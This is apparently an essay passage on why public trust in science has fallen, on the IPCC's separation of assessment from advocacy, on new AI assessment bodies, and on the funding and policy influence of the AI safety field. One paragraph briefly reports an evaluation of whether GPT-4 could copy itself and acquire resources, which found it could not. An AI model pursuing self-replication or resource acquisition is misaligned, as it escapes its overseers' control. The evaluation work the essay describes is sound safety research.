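American conservatives were losing trust in science long before Covid-19. Gauchat (2012), in *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere*, analysed about 30,000 answers to the General Social Survey between 1974 and 2010. Conservatives began the period with more trust in science than liberals or moderates and ended it with less than either. WGBH's *Study Conservatives Trust in Science at Record Low* (2012) reports that 48% of conservatives had a great deal of trust in 1974 and 35% did in 2010. The decline seems to have been gradual, so no single event is likely to explain it.

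Gauchat compared three theories. The first predicted that trust would rise in every group as society came to depend more on science, and the second that it would fall in every group as people grew tired of rule by experts. The third predicted that trust would fall only among conservatives. It fitted the data best, although frequent churchgoers also lost trust.

Gauchat offers two reasons for the decline in conservatives' trust. A new conservative movement hostile to universities built its own think tanks and media. Scientists also took on a larger role in regulation, supplying the evidence that bodies such as the Environmental Protection Agency used to write rules for business. If the second reason is right, scientists lost some conservatives' trust because they influenced regulation, whether or not they campaigned for anything. He told Scientific American that the results for highly educated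 conservatives surprised him most. He thinks they understand better where their ideology conflicts with scientific institutions.

The blog Cultural Cognition objects that Gauchat's analysis rests on one answer to one survey question, about confidence in the people who run the scientific community. Gauchat separated respondents who answered "a great deal" from everyone else. Across the whole period, only 6.6% of respondents said they had hardly any confidence. A conservative who moved from "a great deal" to "only some" had become less enthusiastic, which is different from becoming distrustful. RAND Europe's *Examining public trust in science* observes that researchers rarely study outright distrust directly.

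The date of the split is also uncertain. An earlier post on Cultural Cognition finds hardly any gap between liberals and conservatives until the last 15 years or so of Gauchat's data. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026) compares parties instead and dates their split to about 2005 to 2010. Even the latest of these dates is ten years before the pandemic.

### What each explanation predicts

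Advocacy is only one of several possible causes of these losses. Each should leave a different pattern in the surveys.

| Possible cause | Who should lose trust | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' advocacy | People who oppose the policy or party that scientists support | In fields and countries where scientists campaign, soon after they do |
| Elite cues | Followers of particular leaders, on the left or the right | After those leaders turn against scientists |
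| Attacks on experts | People who believe the attackers | In the fields under attack, even if their scientists stayed silent |
| General distrust of institutions | Most groups | When trust in other institutions falls too |
| Economic insecurity | People who are short of money | Where living standards are poor or falling |

Economic insecurity fits the global figures best. Among people struggling to live on their income, the share who trusted science a lot fell by 8 points between 2018 and 2025, CIDRAP reports, while among people living comfortably it hardly changed. Evelyn Gitau of the Science for Africa Foundation told the news service SciDev.Net that people think science could improve their hard lives but isn't doing so. She pointed to vaccine shortages and to research priorities set elsewhere. None of this has much to do with scientists campaigning for a policy. But Wellcome's staff say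 their survey shows where trust fell, not why. Insecurity also doesn't explain the earlier American decline, since Gauchat found no significant change specific to any income or social class, according to ScienceBlog.

General distrust of institutions explains part of the recent losses. Pearson notes that Americans' confidence in police officers, business leaders and elected officials also fell between 2020 and 2023. In GlobeScan's international poll *Trust in Crisis* (2026), trust in science fell along with trust in charities and the United Nations. But general distrust should have affected Democrats too, and their confidence in scientists barely changed. General distrust also explains the earlier period poorly, because Gauchat did not find the same pattern among conservatives for other secular institutions.

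Part of the gap in trust between Republicans and Democrats may come from people changing parties rather than changing their minds about scientists. The political scientist James Druckman argues that religious people, who tend to trust scientists less, have moved towards the Republicans, and graduates, who tend to trust them more, have moved towards the Democrats. Suppose that 80% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates trust scientists, and that two parties of equal size are each half graduates. Trust is then 65% in both. If people keep their opinions of scientists but switch parties until one is 80% graduates and the other 20%, trust becomes 74% in the first and 56% in the second, an 18-point gap.

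This kind of sorting leaves the national average unchanged, but trust should rise among one party's members and fall among the other's. The General Social Survey shows roughly this pattern over the past two decades, with high confidence rising among Democrats and falling among Republicans. But after April 2020, Republican confidence fell by 22 points in 20 months, Democratic confidence did not rise, and the national figure dropped. Sorting would not produce that result, so many Republicans must have changed their minds.

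Cues from party leaders fit that change better, and they also fit the differences between countries. In the 68-country study, people on the right trusted scientists less in Canada, Brazil, Italy and Britain, while in Indonesia and Malaysia lower trust was associated with being on the left or had no link to politics. Niels Mede, one of the study's leaders, suggests that politicians with different agendas may have encouraged scepticism among their own voters. Scientists' support for left-wing policies would not easily explain lower trust on the left.

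But the timing is a problem for the elite-cue explanation. The parties had already divided over the virus by April 2020, yet Republicans' confidence in scientists was higher than the year before. Trump's early cues about the danger evidently did not damage trust straight away. The loss came later, as politicians argued over restrictions and then vaccines, and as Trump quarrelled with his own advisers. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies science communication, argues that people often reject the policies that follow from a finding rather than the finding itself. People could have reacted to pandemic policies in this way without a cue from anyone.

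The effect of attacks is hard to separate from the effect of cues because party leaders often make the attacks. Surveys from the Annenberg Public Policy Center come closer to isolating the effect of politicians' actions. Confidence in the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration and the NIH fell in 2025, after Trump returned to office and Kennedy took charge of health policy, while people's confidence in their own doctors and other health providers stayed high (Rozansky, 2026, *Public Confidence in One’s Own Healthcare Provider Remains High*). That timing is hard to explain by any new campaign by researchers. But the fall could reflect distrust of the new leaders as much as belief in their criticisms of the old ones.

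The timing of changes in Republicans' confidence offers little support for the view that advocacy did most of the damage. Nature endorsed Biden in October 2020. Some of the fall had probably happened by then, and 14 of the 22 points were lost after November. The magazine Scientific American endorsed Kamala Harris in September 2024. In Pew's survey the following month, Republicans' confidence was 66%, up from 61% a year earlier, though it might have risen further without the endorsement.

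Advocacy has better support as an explanation for differences between fields. In the King's survey, climate researchers faced the widest political divide of any field. But politicians have also attacked them more persistently than other researchers, and their findings imply some of the costliest policies. Comparing fields can't separate the effect of advocacy from the effects of these attacks and policy costs.

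These patterns suggest that advocacy caused a small part of the national and global losses. It may have mattered more for particular fields and audiences. A modest loss can have large consequences if it occurs among a governing party's supporters. Eleonora Alabrese, who worked on both the 68-country study and the experiments on scientists' tweets, warns in the University of Bath's *New global research reveals strong public trust in science* that even a small decline among a minority could affect how policymakers use evidence.

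### Why experimental effects don't add up to a national trend

Experiments have measured how much trust is lost through particular acts of advocacy, though adding up those losses may not give advocacy's share of the total decline. The best place to start is Zhang's study of Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden. Learning of the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' belief that American scientists are impartial by 0.16 standard deviations.

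This effect can be compared with Pew's figures if we assume that trust follows a bell curve and that the effect carries over to Pew's question. If 85% of Republicans had confidence in scientists beforehand, a shift of 0.16 standard deviations would lower that to 81% if every Republican heard about the endorsement. If only one in four did, the loss would be about 1 point, which is too small for a survey of Pew's size to detect reliably.

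The actual fall, from 85% to 63%, is equivalent to about 0.7 standard deviations. Even if every Republican heard about every endorsement and the effects added up in full, it would take more than four endorsements to produce a fall that large. The effects probably would not add up in full, because Zhang's results suggest that each further endorsement does less harm.

How long each loss lasts matters even more. Suppose scientists do something every month that lowers trust by 1 point, and half of the remaining loss wears off each month. After a year, trust is down by about 2 points, compared with 12 if nothing wears off. An experiment that measures reactions within minutes would find the same 1-point effect in both cases.

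Experiments can also understate how much trust advocacy destroys. They usually leave out the hostile commentary that many real voters hear. The comparison group has also lived through years of scientists' campaigning, so an experiment measures the effect of one more act of advocacy rather than how people would regard scientists if none had ever campaigned.

The causes may also work only in combination, in which case the blame can't be divided between them. Suppose trust falls by 10 points after scientists endorse a candidate and the rival party attacks them for it, and it would not have fallen without both. Each caused all 10 points, so no percentage can describe advocacy's share. Scientists could have prevented this loss by staying silent. But if the rival party would have attacked them for some other reason, and that attack had also lowered trust, their silence would have prevented only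 part of the loss, or perhaps none of it.

Researchers could get better evidence by asking the same people how much they trust several scientific fields, both before and after scientists in one of those fields take a partisan position. If trust fell only in that field, and mainly among people who had heard about the position, advocacy would be a likely cause. Researchers would also have to record what politicians and commentators said in the meantime, since their reaction might account for much of the fall.

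## Keeping scientific assessment apart from advocacy

Scientists who want to inform policy without losing trust can have an assessment body report what is known and do any campaigning elsewhere, in their own names. The IPCC has worked this way for nearly four decades, and people designing similar bodies for AI often start from its rules.

### How the IPCC writes a report

Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC 2013), governments first agree on a report's outline. Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts, and the panel's elected bureau picks the authors. It aims for a range of scientific views, a balance of men and women, and a mix of new and experienced authors. Each team should normally include at least two people from developing countries. Critics therefore can't easily dismiss a report as the work of one laboratory or one rich country.

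Governments can also use the outline to keep subjects out. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed even the words "fossil fuel" at this stage, to draw attention away from the main cause of warming.

Outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment on the first draft. Governments and experts get at least eight weeks for the second, and governments comment again on the Summary for Policymakers, a short version written for officials. The panel later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can check how the authors handled an objection. Errors can still get through review, as the false date for the Himalayan glaciers did in 2007.

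This process is slow. In August 2025 the IPCC chose the experts who would write its next assessment, and none of the schedules governments were considering in October 2026 would deliver the first volume before April 2028, according to Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

Authors must also rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how much experts agree. When they can estimate a probability, they express it with a term from a fixed scale.

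| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The scale makes it harder to pass off a hunch as a fact. Readers also know from it to expect some errors. If authors called 30 unrelated findings likely, and each had only the minimum 66% chance of being true, about ten would be wrong.

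The anthropologist Jessica O'Reilly writes in *Part IV* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), a set of essays on how the panel works, that laypeople find this stylised language hard to read. The language also favours research that produces numbers. A close study of how one village copes with drought may be sound and useful, but researchers can seldom attach a probability to it, so it is unlikely to become a "key finding".

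The procedure's most serious weakness is its handling of extreme outcomes. The panel's 2007 report projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any rapid acceleration of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, which scientists did not yet know how to estimate. The report noted the omission, but a planner who looked only at the range would have built sea walls too low for the worst case. James Hansen blamed scientists' reticence. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainties more than they needed consensus. The panel later told authors to cover unlikely but damaging possibilities, and its 2021 report said that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. The procedure can accommodate extremes, but it took 14 years to get a figure like that into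 a summary.

### Line-by-line approval

Government delegates then go through the summary line by line, usually for a week, with the authors on a podium. If a few delegates object to a sentence, they discuss it with the authors at the back of the room. If many object, they move to a separate meeting co-chaired by one rich and one developing country. If the delegates still can't agree, they may record the disagreement or delete the sentence.

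In practice, delegates can't rewrite a finding against the authors' wishes, because the panel would face severe criticism. Removing one is easier. In 2014 they fought over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto treaty had worked. Both related to the negotiations then under way for the Paris climate agreement. Some authors complained that the document had become a summary by policymakers instead of for them. The philosopher John Broome says that he and his co-authors had to threaten to resign before a paragraph on climate justice was kept that year. De Pryck adds that authors may censor themselves when they expect a government to object.

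Delegates also exploit the panel's concern for precise wording. At the 2021 online session, Saudi Arabia objected to the statement that humans had "unequivocally" warmed the climate system. It gave way when the authors replaced "climate system" with the atmosphere, ocean and land. O'Reilly thinks the Saudi delegation demanded exact, quantified wording partly to slow the meeting down.

In return, the panel gets governments' endorsement of its summary. A government that has approved a sentence can hardly dispute it later in treaty negotiations, and De Pryck considers this one of the main reasons policymakers see the panel as legitimate. Readers can also recover some of what delegates removed, because governments accept the long chapters behind the summary as a whole, without editing each line.

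The summary must also be "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". Authors may describe what would follow from different levels of emissions but not recommend one. The rule is hard to apply. In 2001 the panel published a diagram, nicknamed the burning embers, in which colours deepened as temperatures and risks rose. A reviewer for the American government thought the draft came close to prescribing policy, and others thought it put the onset of danger too late. When the chapter was updated for the 2007 report, an American reviewer again found it too prescriptive, but a German one wanted more discussion of the proposal to limit warming to 2°C.

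### Whether facts and values can be kept apart

Defenders of the separation accept that values influence which questions scientists study and which experiments are ethical, but they want scientists to keep values out of the answers. Voters can't remove a toxicologist whose values they dislike, as they can a minister, and an answer that depends on the toxicologist's values is less useful to people who don't share them.

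The philosopher Heather Douglas replies that scientists can't reach an answer without deciding how much evidence is enough, and that this decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a toxicologist must declare a chemical either hazardous or safe. Calling it hazardous is the better choice when

*chance that it is hazardous > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)*

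If missing a danger and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the chance of danger must exceed 50% to justify a warning. If missing a danger is nine times worse, the chance need only exceed 10%. Two toxicologists who both put the chance at 30% could therefore agree on the facts and still give opposite verdicts. Choosing a conventional standard of proof doesn't avoid the problem. Garrard, Fidler and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond Advocacy*, point out that the usual threshold for statistical significance already reflects someone's earlier judgement about how bad each mistake is.

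Scientists could report the 30% and let officials decide what to do about it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed this in 1956, and Gregor Betz has since cited the IPCC's scale of likelihoods as a way to do it. Douglas answers that similar choices arise long before anyone calculates a probability. Her best-known example is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same liver slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who most feared missing a carcinogen had reason to classify them as showing tumours.

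Douglas holds that values may help to decide how much evidence a claim needs, but may never take the place of evidence. A pathologist may count a doubtful tumour because missing one would be dangerous, but not because a higher count would help to get dioxin banned. This distinction is clear in principle, but outsiders can't tell from the count which reason the pathologist had.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, questions whether there is a fixed line between science and policy. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she studied the scientific committees that advise American regulators and found that scientists and officials negotiated which questions were scientific as they worked. The burning embers dispute fits her account, since American and German reviewers drew the line in different places on the same subject.

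These arguments show that no assessment body is perfectly neutral, but not that separating assessment from advocacy is useless. A boundary can matter even when people negotiate where it lies, and counting a borderline tumour is still different from telling a government to ban dioxin. Even Garrard and colleagues, who want scientists to be freer to advocate, say that people can and should separate the probability that a species will die out from the question of how much risk is tolerable. But a body that overstates its neutrality by claiming to be free of values gives its opponents a chance to accuse it of stealth advocacy whenever they find a judgement in its work.

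### Whether experts should campaign as experts

Even if an institution stays neutral, its members may want to protest. Fossen (2025), in *Academic Activism and the Climate Crisis*, sets out two democratic objections to scientists' activism. The first is that scientists who march in lab coats claim more weight for their demands than for those of other citizens, although everyone's demands should count equally. The second is that scientists who present a policy as what the science requires make their opponents look ignorant and close off an argument about values that the public is entitled to have.

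The usual reply is that silence has effects too. The historian Naomi Oreskes compares scientists to sentinels, who must warn of dangers that others cannot see. If the scientists who discovered the threat to the ozone layer had only published their findings, governments might have acted too late.

Fossen accepts this duty to warn but thinks it justifies less than campaigners suppose. He borrows John Stuart Mill's example of an unsafe bridge. A passer-by should make sure that a traveller knows about the danger, but a traveller who understands it may still decide to cross. Warning people is therefore different from demanding that they act. Fossen instead defends protest because companies have kept people from taking in the climate warnings. Governments promised in the Paris Agreement to limit warming and then failed to do enough, so in his view nobody can say that governments considered the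 risk and accepted it. Because scientists who protest are asking politicians to respond seriously to the evidence, he thinks they should avoid calling for very specific policies.

This answer to the second objection is careful, but it depends on a judgement that the protesters' opponents will dispute. Any group that loses a political argument can say that its warning was never properly heard. Fossen limits his case to climate change, and the same case would be harder to make for a danger that governments had never formally promised to prevent.

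Researchers disagree about advocacy. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 people about it in 2018, 27 in the United States and 20 in Britain. Forty-one were natural scientists working on climate and six specialised in communicating climate science. Interviewees worried that advocacy would bias research or appear to, and that scientists would abuse their authority by speaking on subjects outside their field. Their reasons in favour were a duty to defend research against people who misuse it and a duty to warn the public. Many felt drawn to both sides.

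Several scientists were more afraid of their colleagues than of the public. Younger scientists planned to wait to speak out until they had established reputations. Saying "I speak as a citizen" did not seem to help, because journalists had invited them as scientists and audiences heard them that way. Silence also drew criticism. One scientist had been accused of siding with the opponents of climate action for saying nothing, and another compared silence to a doctor not telling a patient about a cancer.

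The interviewees also described how a scientist can become an advocate without noticing. A researcher presents findings to officials and is careful not to recommend a policy. When the policy doesn't change, the researcher assumes that the officials misunderstood and explains again, more insistently. But the officials may have understood the findings and preferred another policy because their values differ from the researcher's.

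Messling and colleagues found some of their interviewees through others, so the group may not be typical. They held the interviews during Donald Trump's first term, when marches in defence of science were recent. The interviews record what scientists feared, which may be worse than what happens. Alabrese's team found that it was worse in the case of political posts.

### Assessment bodies for AI

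The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent in AI to an IPCC assessment. It grew out of a summit that the British government held in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, led the 96 experts who produced the first edition in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but the writers had the final say. Because governments did not control the text, they could not delete a graph from it, but they are also not bound by its conclusions. The report also comes out much more often than IPCC assessments. A second edition followed after a year, and Bengio's team published two shorter updates in between because the technology was changing so quickly.

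The British government supplies the secretariat, so the report depends heavily on one country. Its chair, Bengio, is also an open advocate who signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models and backed a Californian bill to regulate them. The report itself recommends no policies, so assessment and advocacy are separated by document rather than by person. Readers who dislike Bengio's politics may not respect that separation. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second. By then, however, the Trump administration had turned against international governance of AI in general, so its refusal is weak evidence about the effect of Bengio's campaigning.

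The United Nations created its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and must produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy without prescribing it, a mandate closely modeled on the IPCC's. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Because every UN member state had a vote, the panel has a stronger claim to legitimacy in poorer countries than a report run from London, but it is also more exposed to disputes between governments.

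Government AI security institutes do a different job, mainly testing models. Britain's started with £100 million and its American counterpart with about a tenth of that. They have relied largely on voluntary access from companies, so a developer that resented a harsh result could withhold its next model. They are also part of the governments they advise, and politicians have redefined their purpose. In February 2025 British ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in their institute's name and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both went on testing models.

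None of these bodies tries to establish what AI researchers as a whole agree on. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, do this. The conference drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, from universities and companies around the world. Bommasani, who helped to write the first International AI Safety Report, thinks that report should only summarise evidence. He suggests that NeurIPS try a standing working group, a special track for papers that build consensus, and public debates, with researchers surveyed before and after.

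He would start with technical questions that are delaying policy. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with "state of the art" methods, but researchers have not agreed which tests qualify. They also disagree about whether laws should single out models by the amount of computing power used to train them. He would leave others to decide whether to regulate AI at all.

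Bommasani expects colleagues to object that policy is not NeurIPS's business and that AI researchers disagree too much. He answers that the conference already publishes papers on policy, that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people who differ about the future of AI can still agree on how to measure it. These are reasonable grounds for a trial. He is less persuasive about the conference's dependence on the AI industry for much of its funding and many of its participants, which he thinks it could manage much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. A reviewer with a conflict can step aside from one paper, but the conference could not do the same with sponsors whose products the tests and thresholds would govern.

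Seeking consensus could cause more trouble in AI than it did in the IPCC's work on ice sheets. Bommasani acknowledges that it tends to play down extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A statement that most NeurIPS attendees could sign would probably contain the least about the dangers that AI safety researchers consider most important. Surveys would help because they can show that a tenth of researchers expect a disaster even if the rest disagree.

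### Assessment bodies under attack

Neutrality has not protected the IPCC from hostile governments. In 2018 American delegates approved the summary of its report on 1.5°C of warming, but had the minutes record that this did not mean endorsing all of the findings. Later that year the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a move to "welcome" the report at the annual climate talks. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the panel and dozens of other international bodies.

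The remaining members have since struggled to keep it running. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth time to agree when to publish the next reports. They also failed to agree a budget, leaving what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) calls a "serious funding crisis". Many countries want all three volumes ready for a review of global climate action in 2028. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want the volumes on the effects of warming and on cutting emissions to come later. Supporters of a later date say rushing to meet the review would politicise the science. An envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty".

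On 4 December governments agreed the IPCC's 2027 budget but postponed the decision on its report schedule until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The panel's chair had warned that the reports would miss the 2028 review unless governments settled the schedule by the end of 2026. The panel announced that its work could continue, but Robert Vautard, who helps to lead the volume on climate science, called the announcement "misleading" because the work could continue only under very difficult conditions.

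None of this required anyone to refute a finding. Governments that want to weaken the panel can fight over its funding and schedule, and separating assessment from advocacy doesn't prevent that, though it may still protect the panel's credibility. Nobody can say how the IPCC would have fared had it campaigned, but its opponents could have argued more easily for ignoring it, and governments would hardly have approved its summaries line by line. The AI bodies have had much less time to build that kind of support. The International AI Safety Report would be particularly easy to stop, since a single government runs its secretariat.

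## How AI safety researchers gained influence, and where their standing is weak

Ten years ago hardly any government would have paid for a report on the dangers of advanced AI. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the Montreal professor David Krueger recalls that most academics regarded people who worried that AI might cause human extinction as "very fringe". These people gained an audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when officials suddenly needed a view on a technology few of them understood. Haas expected experts to gain influence in such situations, and AI safety researchers had been preparing answers for years.

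### Open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not ask companies to stop other research or withdraw products already on sale. More than 30,000 people signed it, but it did not lead to a pause. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected companies to stop, because they were in a "race to the bottom". When Senator Mike Rounds brought up the letter at a hearing that spring, people in the room thought a pause was unwise, according to Pirate Wires' *Even The Politicians Thought the Open Letter Made No Sense*.

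The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, pointed to other results. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) notes that the European Union had since strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. But ChatGPT was pushing governments towards regulation anyway, so the letter's own effect is uncertain.

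Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center wanted to make such fears easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. The statement recommended no policy, so people who disagreed about policy could sign it. Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the statement carefully, and he hosted the first international AI safety summit that November.

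Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely. He was persuasive because he was warning about methods he had helped to invent, much like a company toxicologist admitting a hazard. The executives' signatures are harder to interpret. Their warning is more convincing if calling a product dangerous loses customers than if it advertises the product's power or invites rules that would keep out competitors.

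The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025 and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both signed. The institute also lists the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the Democratic official Susan Rice and researchers at four leading AI companies as signers. Their political range made the statement hard to dismiss as partisan, but neither the United States nor China had adopted a ban by the following summer.

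### Posts and tests inside government

Other researchers went to work for the government. American law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service has paid such fellows since 2022. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had effectively created Horizon and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. The three senators then leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

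According to Horizon's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*, more than 80 fellows had received full-time placements since 2022, and another 35 would follow in 2026. A large majority of former fellows stay in policy or public service. Congress is short of such people. As late as October 2026, no member of the House seemed to employ anyone who worked only on AI (Irwin's *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, 2026). Other organizations supply people too. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announces 15 technologists for Congress in 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists, the lobby that atomic scientists founded in 1945, now has fellows studying how the government should evaluate AI models (*Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier*, 2026).

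The fellows' effect on policy is hard to determine. Republican Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and in 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Many national security conservatives wanted tighter chip controls anyway, and offices that already care about AI are more likely to take a fellow.

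Officials came to rely more directly on technical evaluations. Testers give a model dangerous tasks, such as finding flaws in software or planning how to produce a virus, and measure how far it gets. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and found that it could not do so effectively. Its evaluation team later became an independent organisation, METR. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American government's AI safety institute test major models before release, and that autumn the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude.

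Testing AI models is the science arbiter's role, since a test can show whether a model helps someone make a virus without settling what the law should do about it. But few people can run the tests, and they move among the same employers. Transformer notes that Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, and later became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

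### Laws in California and New York

Researchers first came close to winning a binding American law in California. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 with support from the Center for AI Safety's political arm. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would also have exposed them to lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. Hinton and Bengio backed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford AI researcher, opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, saying that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them and might give the public a false sense of security.

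Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to lead a study of what the state should do. Their group recommended more transparency, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built many of its ideas into SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Under the law, large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation.

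New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

SB 53 became law after a group that included an opponent of SB 1047 had assessed the evidence, which supports the case for separating assessment from advocacy. But the bill also required much less of companies than SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed it, so Newsom might have signed it without the assessment.

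### Pressure from employees

AI companies depend on a small number of skilled people, who can embarrass an employer by leaving. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Journalists then revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticise it or risk losing their shares, and the company dropped the condition. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn the public about dangers. California's SB 53 later gave some employees legal protection when they report catastrophic risks.

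Employees have also used their power against people who wanted to restrain a company. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Two of the directors who removed him had links to EA, though the board said it dismissed him for a lack of candour.

### Money from a few donors

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer. Other donors with ties to EA fund much of the training for new researchers. Critics say this gives a few rich people too much control over what policymakers hear. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Lazzaro (2023), writing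 in Fortune, called the network's influence covert, in effect accusing it of stealth advocacy.

Horizon replies that it pursues no policy goals, does not screen applicants for their views on AI risk and lets host offices direct fellows' work. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2022 that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. These placements are better evidence against the charge of party bias than against Stretton's objection, which would apply even to a perfectly bipartisan programme.

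Defenders also say that few others would fund the work. Federal agencies have shown little interest in research on keeping AI systems under human control, while EA donors took the subject seriously early. Recipients insist that they are independent, and some evidence supports them. The think tank RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. In January 2024 it reported that teams planning a mock biological attack did no better with the language models of the time than with the internet alone, a finding that did little to support its funder's case. Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, published an article criticising the field's dependence on EA money.

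Donors can shape a field without dictating any result. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, "misguided". He attributes that enthusiasm partly to grant-makers' preferences.

Researchers who never discuss parties can still seem partisan because of their donors' politics. About 70% of effective altruists lean left, according to a 2024 survey cited by Forlini (2026) in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, and Trump officials made the movement a target in September 2026. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative campaign group, claims in *The $43 Billion Machine* that 99.8% of the political giving by a set of donors it links to AI safety went to Democrats. Those donors include people such as Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who has invested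 heavily in AI companies, so the figure is weak evidence about the field. But the group also claims that Moskovitz, the field's largest funder, has given $135 million to Democrats and nothing to Republicans.

### Working for the companies they want to regulate

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns rules meant to restrain it into rules that benefit it. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, criticized proposals to license developers of advanced AI as regulatory capture. She told Politico that licences would entrench the few companies able to meet the requirements.

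Personal and financial ties to Anthropic made the charge more plausible. Moskovitz invested in the company in 2021. A senior Open Philanthropy official sat on its board, and another, Holden Karnofsky, is married to its president. Moskovitz promised to redirect any returns to philanthropy. Open Philanthropy argued that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones.

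Three of the largest AI developers fought SB 1047, which is evidence against the claim that the bill was designed to protect them, and better evidence than anyone's stated motives. Altman had asked Congress for a licensing system the year before, so a company's support for regulation in general is a poor guide to how it will treat a particular bill. Capture could still take a milder form. SB 53 largely requires companies to publish the kind of safety plan that the leading ones had already begun to write, and critics can reasonably ask whether its requirements are so modest because those companies had a say in it.

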